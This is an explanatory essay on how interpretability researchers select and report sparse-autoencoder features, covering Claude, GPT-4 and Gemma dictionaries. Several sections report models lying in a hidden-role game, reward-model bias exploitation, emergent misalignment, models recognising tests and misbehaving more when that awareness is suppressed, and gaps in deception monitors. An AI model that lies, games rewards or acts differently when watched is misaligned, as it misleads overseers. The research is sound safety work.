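| Political revolution | None |

The author concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a consistent set of features, so whether a dictionary contains a particular important feature might depend on chance.

A commenter objected to treating the appendix as exhaustive, and was 80% confident that searching the larger dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the missing latents. The author accepted that the list might be incomplete.

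The appendix is incomplete. It omits the secrecy, sycophantic praise and internal conflict latents, which come from the smallest dictionary and appear in the main text. All six latents under "Representations of Self" are from the largest dictionary, although the questions about the model itself had produced a dozen from the smallest. One of those dozen is for an AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity. The 34M list has a similar latent, for an AI that becomes sentient and revolts against humanity. These two match at least as closely as some of the seven matches in the tally, but the tally couldn't include them because the smallest dictionary's latent isn't in the appendix.

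The matches also depend on judgement. The post pairs "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with people fooling others, but finds no match for betrayal, even though the larger dictionary has the latent for treacherous turns. Reclassifying one or two labels would noticeably change the proportion.

The figure of 7 out of 22 therefore depends on where the team searched and what they chose to print, as well as on what the dictionaries contain. The question behind it is still worth answering, and the team could do so for these 22 latents by finding each one's nearest neighbours in the larger dictionary, as they did for the bridge latent.

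### From knowing about lies to telling them

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of these latents. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. We should expect a model trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots to represent both, so finding the latents shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. Anthropic likewise says in its announcement that the sycophancy latent shows only that Claude could be sycophantic.

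The team also states that their work doesn't show that any of the latents are useful for safety, only that many might plausibly be. They consider it more important to find out when such latents are active. One reason they are optimistic is that some latents, such as the one for unsafe code, respond to both abstract discussions and concrete cases. If this were generally true, a dictionary trained on discussions of deception might also detect real instances of it.

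*The Secret Agenda* (2025), by DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, tests this hope. The researchers adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. They gave each model a ready-made transcript of five rounds in which it was the secret leader of the Fascists. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but the winner of the election can pardon a lie. If the model tells the truth, it will probably lose.

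All 38 models in the study lied at least once. The rates are uncertain because each model had only 2 to 30 trials. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials. The prompt also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the results don't show how often models would lie without such encouragement. The study still provides clear lies for testing latents, because the transcript gives the model's faction and its answer is either true or false.

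For Google's Gemma 2, the researchers searched the Gemma Scope labels for words like "deception" and "manipulation", then checked which of the latents were active when the model lied:

| Automatic label | During the lies |
|---|---|
| Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |
| Deception and betrayal | Inactive in most examples |
| Deception and manipulation | Inactive in most examples |
| Falsehoods in political speech | Inactive in most examples |
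| Misinformation in news contexts | Inactive in most examples |

DeLeeuw and colleagues found much the same in a few transcripts from an earlier study, in which a simulated stockbroker hides insider trading from its managers. They concluded that automatic labels are unreliable for detecting deception.

This is probably right, but the results support it less firmly than the title suggests in claiming that current safety tools "are blind". The study gives no activation rates, so a reader can't tell how often each latent was active, and it reports no comparison with honest answers in the same game. The secrecy latent may have been active because the game's rules include many hidden roles, in which case it would be active on an honest confession too. Two of the four latents in the table that were mostly inactive also appear in the study's appendix as "consistently flagged". This may refer to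 the keyword search rather than to activity, but the wording is confusing.

The inactive latents may be labelled correctly. A candidate who lies by saying "I am a Liberal" produces a sentence about political allegiance, not deception, so a latent could respond perfectly to texts that describe deceit and still be inactive on this sentence. The mistake would then be to assume that a latent for a subject also detects the corresponding behaviour. Claude's unsafe code latent seemed to do both, but vulnerable code is visible in the text, while a lie may look exactly like a true statement.

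### Turning deception down

The same researchers tried to stop the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, in a version of the game where the factions were snails and slugs. They used a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to adjust more than 100 of the model's latents on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 suppresses a latent completely.

The model kept claiming to be a snail both when the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" latent was suppressed and when it was raised to the maximum. Suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the dashboard could remove a topic.

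The main text reports that no deception latent produced an honest answer when turned all the way down. The appendix describes three exceptions to the general failure of steering. Suppressing three latents together occasionally stopped the lying but made the model's output much less coherent. Raising a latent for articles and linking words in formal declarations led to guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Raising the latent labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it had otherwise answered honestly.

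Raising a latent for deception can therefore produce a lie, as it did with secrecy in Claude, but suppressing one such latent doesn't necessarily prevent lies. This could be because several latents contribute to the same behaviour, so that strongly raising one may be enough to cause it, while the others can still produce it when one is suppressed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw a similar pattern when they suppressed three latents separately and then together. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that latents for lying are so closely tied to playing the game that removing them ruins both.

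### Finding latents from lies instead of labels

Researchers can avoid labels by starting with examples of the behaviour and looking for latents that distinguish them. DeLeeuw and colleagues did this with 149 prompts about insider trading. They sorted a Llama model's answers into executed trades, trades found but not executed, and refusals. When they plotted the activations of all the latents, trades and refusals formed separate clusters, in dictionaries for both an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model. They take this as a sign that unlabelled activations could help detect deception or rule violations.

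The latents that differed most were labeled as quantity fields in structured data, securities market regulation, financial trading transactions and code for executing trades, which suggests a simpler explanation. An answer that places an order will differ from a refusal in these respects whether or not the order is legal. Comparing illegal trades with similar legal ones would show whether the latents are related to misconduct, though not whether they are related to lying about a trade.

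*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) comes closer to studying lying by comparing a model's activity under instructions to answer truthfully with its activity under instructions to deceive. In each layer, the researchers picked the two latents whose activations differed most between these conditions. On a dataset of common claims, the latents picked in layers 16 and 32 separated the conditions with very little overlap. Those in layer 16 were active almost only under truthful instructions, and those in layer 32 mainly under deceptive ones.

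A few latents can therefore distinguish the conditions almost like a switch. But the researchers chose them because they differed so much between conditions, so some separation on the same data was inevitable. The conditions also differ in what the model is told to do, and a latent could respond to the instruction itself. The Secret Agenda game would be a useful test of the same latents, because nobody tells the model to lie in it.

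In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared detectors that use many latents at once with detectors that use the model's ordinary activation vectors. They had expected latents to isolate the deception signal more cleanly, but the two kinds of detector performed about equally well on Gemma 2 27B. The dictionary retains the information needed to recognise some lies, but splitting the activity into latents didn't make those lies easier to detect.

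The type of lie mattered much more. In a separate experiment on ordinary activations of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, Moustafa and colleagues tested a linear classifier on four kinds of lie that differed from its training examples. For comparison, they trained a new classifier on half of each test set, using the model's activity after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive. The scores give the chance that a random lie looks more deceptive to the classifier than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5:

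| Lie | Classifier trained on other examples | Classifier trained on half of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model, such as that it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the new classifiers were given the follow-up question. Still, a score of 0.13 is far worse than guessing. The classifier had learned something that separates lies from honest answers in its training examples but gives nearly reversed results when the lie is a denial of knowledge, possibly because such a denial resembles an ordinary, honest refusal.

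If lies don't share a signal, a single latent for deception can't detect them all, even if its label is accurate. The Claude latents might then be useful as a set, with different ones responding to different kinds of lie, but researchers would have to test each one on real lies and on honest answers that look similar.

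## The Kobe Bryant prompt and features chosen by their effects

Templeton and colleagues found most of their showcased latents by checking which ones were active on a prompt. But a latent can be very active and still have little influence on the model's answer, so they also ranked latents by their effect on the next word. Their main example is a prompt to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A California latent was among the five with the largest effect, even though the prompt doesn't mention California.

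### Estimating an effect and measuring it

The direct way to measure a latent's effect is ablation, which means setting it to zero, as in the 2023 test of the Arabic latent. This takes a separate run for each active latent at each token. The Kobe Bryant prompt has about 13 tokens, so if 300 latents are active at each one, ablating them all takes about 3,900 runs.

Attribution is a much faster estimate. The researchers choose two possible next tokens, such as "Sacramento" and "Albany", and take the difference between their logits, the model's raw scores. They then compute the gradient of this difference, which is how much it would change if each number in the activation vector rose slightly. The attribution of latent $i$ is:

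$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}\big), \qquad \mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\big)$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction and $\ell$ a logit. Take latents A and B from the toy dictionary at the start, and suppose the gradient is (0.1, 0, 1.5):

| Latent | Direction | Activation | Direction · gradient | Attribution |
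|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Latent A is more active, but B matters ten times as much for the choice between the two cities.

The estimate can fail because a gradient describes tiny changes, and switching off a latent is a large change. Suppose a latent strengthens the prediction of Sacramento as its activation rises to 1, but has no further effect above 1. At an activation of 2, the gradient along its direction is zero, so its attribution is zero, even though removing the latent would weaken the prediction. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used attribution to decide which latents to ablate, but for their two worked examples they ablated every active latent.

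### Latents for steps that the prompt leaves out

In the simpler example, the prompt is "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the completion is "sad", and the alternative is "happy". Attribution and ablation give the same top two latents, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness latent is already active on "John feels", so the model seems to have partly inferred his mood by then. The most active latents are less informative. Excluding several that respond to the start of any text, the top three are the latent for wanting to be alone, one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone".

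The other prompt is "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The team used Albany for comparison because it was the model's most likely wrong answer among capitals that are a single token. These five latents had the largest ablation effects, and the same five had the highest attributions in a slightly different order:

| Latent | Named in the prompt? | Rank by activation, where given |
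|---|---|---|
| Kobe Bryant | Yes | – |
| California | No | 97th |
| Capitals | Yes | – |
| Los Angeles | No | 162nd |
| Los Angeles Lakers | No | 70th |

The three latents for things the prompt doesn't name are the interesting ones, because the model must have supplied those facts itself. An ordinary search could easily have missed the California latent, because it responds most strongly to text that follows a mention of California and might not rank highly on the word itself.

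The capitals latent has a surprisingly large effect. Albany is also a capital, so a latent that simply favoured capitals would raise the logits for both Sacramento and Albany and leave the difference between them mostly unchanged. The large effect suggests that the model combines "capital" with "California" to favour Sacramento in particular.

The ten latents with the largest ablation effects included three of the ten most active latents and eight of the ten with the highest attributions. Three is still much better than chance. If 1,000 different latents were active on the prompt (an invented figure), two random lists of ten would share 0.1 latents on average.

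Across both prompts, the correlation with ablation effects was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation. Squared, these correlations mean that attribution accounts for about 66% of the variation in ablation effects, and activation for about 1%. The difference is large, but two prompts chosen as illustrations can't show how accurate attribution is on a typical prompt.

Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the five latents were relevant to the question or just to Kobe Bryant. They asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, an answer that begins with "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivalries, enemies and competitors, while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. This is a good control because the California latent could easily have stayed near the top.

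All five latents come from the same layer, though, so the experiment can't show whether the model went from the Lakers to Los Angeles to California or directly retrieved the fact that Bryant played in California.

### Choosing prompts instead of latents

Ranking latents by their effects leaves less room for picking attractive ones by hand, but the team still had to choose the prompt and the two completions. They call the Kobe Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With other comparison tokens, they sometimes found latents for trivia questions or places in general. They suspect these latents push the model to name a city at all, rather than complete the sentence with something uninformative.

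This dependence on the comparison isn't necessarily a flaw, since "Why Sacramento rather than Albany?" and "Why a city rather than some other phrase?" are different questions, and we should expect different latents to matter for each. But a team that tries several comparisons and publishes the most interesting one is again selecting what readers see.

On some other prompts, the latents with the largest effects mainly represented the words of the prompt or the upcoming output, with no interesting steps in between. The team attributes this to most of the relevant computation happening before or after the middle layer, and had preliminary evidence for this from dictionaries trained on other layers. They don't say how many prompts the method failed on.

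### Insight on about a quarter of prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which estimate how latents affect one another and the answer. They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried".

For these graphs, the researchers replaced the sparse autoencoder with a cross-layer transcoder, a related network that learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons in every layer. Their transcoder had 30 million latents. For each prompt, they computed how much each active latent influenced later ones, removed weak connections, and grouped similar latents by hand. The resulting diagram can show the order of steps, which the Kobe Bryant experiment couldn't.

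One of their prompts is similar to the Kobe Bryant one. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers "Austin". The graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with latents for capitals, to Austin, as well as a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step affects the answer despite the shortcut.

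The reported rate is useful, but "satisfying" is the researchers' own judgement, and they also chose which prompts to try. A quarter is enough to make success likely for anyone who can keep trying. If each prompt independently had a one-in-four chance, the probability of at least one satisfying graph in ten attempts would be:

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

Prompts about the same behaviour probably succeed or fail together more often than this assumes. Still, a published graph by itself is little evidence of how often the same mechanism appears. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They found latents for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the rhyming poems they studied, and they don't know whether the model didn't plan rhymes in the rest or the transcoder missed the plans.

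The researchers labelled and grouped the latents before measuring the effects of changing them, and they tried to run these tests only after choosing the case studies. This order makes it harder to adjust a label to fit a result, or to keep only the prompts on which the tests worked. It doesn't stop researchers from choosing prompts whose graphs support an appealing explanation.

Some of the case studies contradicted the researchers' expectations, which is reassuring. They thought Claude would improvise its rhymes, but found that it represented candidates such as "rabbit" before starting the line. They also studied a model that another group had trained to exploit known biases of reward models, which score answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Latents for these biases contributed when the model recommended chocolate in soup, but other pathways contributed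 more. The researchers would probably have left that example out if they were reporting only results that neatly confirmed their expectations.

Selection also happens within each graph. Lindsey and colleagues call a large fraction of the active latents and connections "boring", such as those that represent only that a prompt is about maths. Leaving them out makes the diagrams readable, but it also makes the interesting path look like a larger share of the computation than it is.

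### Reusing the successful examples

Other researchers have since built on these case studies. The philosophy paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses one in which Claude reads about a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and nausea. The graph links these symptoms to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and then to further symptoms of preeclampsia. The paper concludes that Claude took an understanding-like route rather than a superficial one, but notes that the graph only approximates the model.

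That conclusion is reasonable for this prompt but would be much weaker for medical questions in general, because a graph with only superficial associations is less likely to become a case study.

Questions about state capitals have become a standard test for methods that interpret graphs automatically. *ADAG* (2026), which groups and describes the parts of a graph, calls the Dallas circuit particularly well understood and tests on a dataset of such questions. It reports that earlier work found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the two-step process isn't peculiar to Claude. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, group latents by how they respond to a set of test prompts. A forum summary, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports results on two "classic" capitals circuits.

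It makes sense to start with questions where people already know roughly what the answer should be. But these questions became classics because the graphs worked so well on them, so success on them is weak evidence of how well the graphs work on the other three-quarters of prompts. Researchers can now investigate those prompts with *circuit-tracer*, a public software library that computes attribution graphs for any prompt on a model with a suitable transcoder. A simple study would be to write a hundred varied prompts in advance and publish every graph, including the useless ones.

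### Ranking latents by what training changed

OpenAI used a different kind of ranking to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They then looked for latents that had become more active and could cause the malicious answers.

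| Step | Latents left |
|---|---|
| Take the whole dictionary | 2.1 million |
| Rank by the average rise in activation on 44 test questions, across nine misaligned models | 1,000 |
| Steer the original GPT-4o with each latent at the same strength | 40 |
| Adjust the strength for each latent, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers | 10 |

The researchers interpreted the ten latents only after this filtering, so an appealing label couldn't help a latent get onto the list. They named each latent by its rank in the second step. The "toxic persona" latent, which had the strongest effect, was number 10, and the others ranked between 31st and 573rd. None of the nine latents whose activation had risen most made the final list. Ranking by change produced a useful shortlist but was a poor guide to which latents had the strongest effects, so the steering tests were essential for finding them.

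The order of the steps makes this procedure less subjective than picking latents by label, but some settings were based on experience. Wang and colleagues chose the steering strength for the 1,000 candidates because it had usually produced interesting behaviour without making the model incoherent. They also used the same 44 questions to rank the latents and to test their effects. With so many candidates, some of the best scores may be partly due to luck.

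Further tests make luck an unlikely explanation for the toxic persona latent. Turning it down reduced malicious answers in the misaligned models. It also activated on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation was higher on a random role-play jailbreak of this kind than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. These prompts were not used in the ranking.

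The increase in this latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. That result is less independent, because the team chose the latent partly for its increase in nine of those models. The models trained on subtly bad advice are a fairer test because they weren't among the nine.

In practice, the method may have to work when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the training data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so somebody could have found them by reading a hundred labels. But the steering step requires a behaviour to test for, and the team acknowledges that the behaviour it studied was already known, easy to grade and the result of a brief training run.

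The ranking also considers only latents that became more active. Bad training could work by weakening something useful instead. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) addresses this by taking the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most for each subject. It also uses a different comparison:

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i(M_{\text{misaligned}}) - \bar a_i(M_{\text{aligned}})$$

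Here $\bar a_i$ is the latent's average activation, and the aligned model was trained on harmless examples from the same subject. Suppose training on either good or bad car advice raises the average activation of a latent for engines from 1 to 4. A comparison with the original model would give the latent a score of 3, while a comparison with the aligned model gives it zero. Wang and colleagues reduced the same problem by averaging over several subjects.

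This is a better way to isolate the effect of the bad examples. However, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* then selects manually from the calculated candidates, based on the latents' explanations and with priority for latents that appear for several subjects. The final list therefore again depends on labels and on what the researchers find plausible.

### Features in system cards

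Companies also use selected latents to assess new models before release, and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) combines comparisons between stages of training with steering and classification. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often during the later stages of training. This suggested that the model had become better at recognising when somebody was testing it.

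Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic then suppressed such latents, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved about as well as earlier Claude models or better. The selected latents therefore affect the behaviour that the safety tests measure, which matters more than whether their labels sound right.

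But the latents explain only a small part of it. Anthropic tried to use their activations to predict when the model would say that it was being tested. The latents could do this partly by responding to the statement itself, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the prompts. The predictions were weaker but still better than chance. The latents also weakly predicted whether the model would misbehave when it said nothing about a test, but neither kind of prediction was accurate enough to serve as a reliable alarm.

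For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic selected latents by both effect and subject. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, says Anthropic used gradient-based attribution to identify causally important latents, as in the Kobe Bryant example. The latents' labels include "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A high attribution is evidence that a latent matters for a particular output, not that its label is right.

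Anthropic also used latents to monitor the model's training. *Section 4b* of the summary describes an automated system that identified latents for deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), and checked samples of training transcripts. Selecting latents by concept risks choosing ones that stay inactive when the behavior occurs, as in the Secret Agenda experiments, where most of the deception latents found by keyword search were inactive while the model lied. Researchers can read the transcripts that such a system flags, but they also need to read some unflagged ones to learn what it misses.

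## OpenAI's GPT-4 features and Google's open dictionaries

In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Google DeepMind followed in July with Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries that anyone can download. OpenAI disclosed more about how it picked its examples, but Google made it much easier to check latents beyond the chosen examples.

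### The examples OpenAI printed

OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), introduces its examples as "some interpretable features we found". One feature responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Its example texts include a remark that every software system has warts and a complaint that churches have become warped. Another expresses wonder at the "perfection" of the picture of the world in our brains, so the feature may respond to perfection as well as to flaws.

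In the research paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) write that they "stumbled upon" many interesting latents. They also searched by attribution, much as Anthropic did with the Kobe Bryant prompt. In a dictionary for GPT-2 small, this quickly led them to a latent for profanity. Setting it to negative values made the model swear much less, although it sometimes still copied swear words from the prompt. They explain that "typical features are not of particular interest", which is a good reason to search by attribution but also means that the search provides little evidence about typical latents.

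In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues added two figures with three latents each, one captioned "cherry-picked" and the other "random". Each figure shows five top examples and five random activating texts per latent. Only the cherry-picked latents have labels, so the descriptions of the other three below are inferred from their top examples. The last column shows how many of the random texts fit the label or description.

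| Latent | How chosen | Description | Random texts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17441 | Cherry-picked | Ratification, in several languages | 5 of 5 |
| 28719 | Cherry-picked | Adenosine and dopamine receptors | 4 of 5, if any mention of dopamine counts |
| 50233 | Cherry-picked | Comparisons | 4 of 5 |
| 47982 | Random | "By" before a means or cause | 4 of 5 |
| 63607 | Random | Names of academies | 3 of 5 |
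| 6548 | Random | Comments in computer code | At least 2 of 5 |

The random latents look somewhat less consistent, but they are far from meaningless. For latent 63607, every top example mentions an academy, while the random texts include a journal called an archive and a museum called the Hall of Flame. Six latents are too few to measure how much the cherry-picking helped, and the captions don't identify the model. Still, printing both cherry-picked and random latents, with top and random texts for each, gives readers some idea of the effect of selection that they couldn't get from good examples alone.

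### A viewer for 65,536 latents

OpenAI also published a website for browsing features. Willison's blog post *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, written the day of the release, describes a homepage of highlighted features and an "I'm feeling lucky" button that opens a random one. According to a note on the site, only 65,536 features were available, which is about 0.4% of the GPT-4 dictionary. The button gives a fair sample of the whole dictionary only if OpenAI chose those features at random.

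The site showed activations on a public text collection instead of OpenAI's internal training data, so a latent for something rare in the public texts could look less active than it is. Visitors could also find latents that would be unlikely to appear in an announcement. Willison's favourite, number 5140, seemed to respond to divine approval, patients listing their medicines for a doctor, and reports sent to the Admiralty.

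OpenAI's announcement acknowledges that many latents activate "with no clear pattern" or have spurious activations unrelated to their usual concept. It also says the team has no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid. In the paper, Gao and colleagues write that most latents in their GPT-2 small dictionaries seemed interpretable even on random activating texts, but that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately tied to one meaning. They don't give a percentage for either model.

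A latent's top examples can be misleading. One recurring GPT-2 latent is active on about 20% of tokens, and the random texts that activate it typically look unrelated. Its top examples, however, are highly repetitive, such as lists of dates or chess moves, so a reader who saw only those would naturally call it a repetition feature.

### Testing for 61 known concepts

Gao and colleagues also scored whole dictionaries without picking latents by hand. For one score, they collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, including whether a text is base64, whether a person is a politician and which language a parliamentary speech is in. For each task, they tried to predict the answer from one latent at a time and kept the best result:

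$$\min_{i,w,b}\ E\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $z_i$ is the encoder's output for latent $i$. The function $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, and fitting sets $w$ and $b$. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score about 0.69.

When the team used single entries of GPT-4's activation vector instead of latents, the average was 0.600. The GPT-4 dictionaries did better, and they kept improving during training even though the training didn't use the 61 concepts. On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally did better too. A larger dictionary also gives the search more chances to find a good match by luck, but luck can't explain why a single dictionary improved during training.

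This method requires researchers to pick concepts by hand instead of latents. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. At most 61 latents contribute to a dictionary's score, so the score can be excellent even if nearly all the others are meaningless. The probe also uses latent values from before the encoder sets the weaker ones to zero, so a latent can pass the test without being active on the texts used.

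### Precision and recall of an explanation

The other main score tests whether a simple explanation can predict when a latent is active. Gao and colleagues used an improved version of an existing program, Neuron to Graph, which writes explanations as lists of short phrases. The program takes a text that activates the latent and cuts words from the beginning as long as the latent keeps at least half of its original activation. It then replaces the remaining words one by one with a blank to find which ones matter.

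Their example of a bad explanation comes from an earlier OpenAI study, in which a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose that a text collection contains "stop" 1,000 times, including 60 times after "don't" and 40 times after "can't" (invented figures), and that the unit is active on exactly those 100:

| Explanation | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any "stop" | 1,000 | 10% | 100% |
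| "don't stop" | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| "don't stop" or "can't stop" | 100 | 100% | 100% |

Precision is how often the unit is active when the explanation matches, and recall is how often the explanation matches when the unit is active. This reverses the usual comparison, because the explanation is now the detector and the unit's activity is the target. Recall here is what was called specificity for the volcano latent, and precision is what was called sensitivity. "Any stop" has perfect recall but poor precision because, like the label "brain sciences" in Anthropic's follow-up tests, it is much broader than what the unit responds to.

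The 2024 version of the paper includes two real examples. One latent, apparently for pranks and puns, has an explanation with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. When the explanation's phrases match, the latent is almost always active, but they miss nearly half of its activations. The explanation for the other latent, which seems to respond to digits in dates, codes and usernames, has a precision of only 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. The low scores could be due to the latent itself, or to a method that can't describe such a pattern in a few short phrases.

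The results for GPT-2 small were encouraging, and explanations worked best for dictionaries with many latents of which few are active at once. Instead of a sparsity penalty, OpenAI used a fixed limit, which keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. In the toy dictionary at the start, a limit of one would keep only latent A. Compared with the penalty, the limit raised recall more than 1.5 times while precision fell by less than a tenth. This suggests that many of the weak activations under the penalty were noise, as Anthropic suspected for the bridge feature.

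But these explanations failed to capture most of the dictionaries' reconstruction. When the team replaced the real activations with those predicted from the phrases, GPT-2 small did better in the best case than a model that uses only the previous token. The method is least useful for the abstract latents that companies prefer to show. It would probably fail on GPT-4's latent for flawed things, for example, because no short list of phrases covers warts, warped churches and imperfect people.

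### Effects on the model and a flattering percentage

Another score measures how narrowly a latent affects the output. The team set a latent to zero, recorded the change in the logit of every possible token at 16 positions, and calculated:

$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\sum_j|\Delta_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j\Delta_j^2}}\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is one of the changes, $V$ is the number of possible tokens and $T$ is the number of positions. If a tenth of the logits change equally and the others stay the same, the score is 10%. The score was 10% to 14% for latents in GPT-2 small, compared with about 60% for single entries of the activation vector. A narrow effect should make a latent easier to use, but the score doesn't measure whether the effect matches a label.

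The team also replaced GPT-4's activity with the 16-million-latent reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On the usual scale, where 0% is the model's performance with all the activity set to zero and 100% is its original performance, the reconstruction scored 98.2%. But zeroing everything ruins a model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the computing power needed to train an equally good model from scratch, which was 10% of what GPT-4 took. OpenAI reported this less flattering figure in its announcement.

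### What Google released

Outside researchers could download OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 small, but not the one for GPT-4. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, argue that dictionaries for proprietary models are hard for others to build on. They also point out that training a full set takes a great deal of computing power. Theirs took over 20% as much as training GPT-3.

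| | Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters; some layers of the 27-billion version | Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Dictionaries for chat versions | A few, for one model | One for every dictionary of a base model |
| Tools that link layers | None listed | Crosscoders for all sizes; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |
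| Repeated training with other random seeds | None listed | For some dictionaries |
| Licence | Open, for any use with attribution | The same |

The first release of Gemma Scope contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active latents. Together they have more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. That total is close to the reported size of Anthropic's largest dictionary, but the largest single dictionary in Gemma Scope has only about a million latents.

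Google was less explicit than OpenAI about how it chose its examples. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), shows a feature "apparently related to idioms", which is active on phrases such as "hit the nail on the head", but doesn't explain why the team chose it. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts Google's dictionaries, has an introductory demonstration, also called *Gemma Scope* (2024). Its opening page offers a beginner-friendly tour with interesting content but gives no rule for choosing examples. Neuronpedia's newer demonstration, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), does name a theme, safety-relevant features in the chat version of the largest Gemma 3 model. Visitors can't tell from the theme how many candidate features the team rejected.

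### What an outsider can check

With the weights, people can test a latent on texts they choose themselves, which a gallery of preselected texts doesn't allow. They could find the idiom latent by running the displayed phrases through the model, then try a sentence about a carpenter who literally hits a nail on the head. If the latent is just as active, it responds to familiar phrases rather than figurative meaning. They could also collect idioms that aren't in the announcement and count how often the latent misses them.

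A full release also shows what a dictionary mostly contains, which readers could not learn from the idiom feature or a selection of safety-relevant latents. The Gemma Scope map by Hussein and colleagues, for example, has many latents for programming, probably because the training data contained so much code.

Some disputes about Claude's features would be easier to settle on Gemma. For one layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model, Google released dictionaries in seven sizes, from about 16,000 latents to a million. A researcher could take every deception latent in a small dictionary and look for its nearest neighbour in a larger one, instead of comparing two incomplete lists of labels, as in the forum post about Claude.

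McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained some dictionaries more than once from different random starting points, so researchers can check whether a latent recurs. A latent that appears only once is more likely to be an accident of training. *Gemma Scope 2* also adapted the dictionaries for chat models to conversations, using public collections of user prompts and Gemma's own answers. Researchers can therefore study latents that matter mainly in conversation. Anthropic's example texts for Claude 3 Sonnet did not include conversations.

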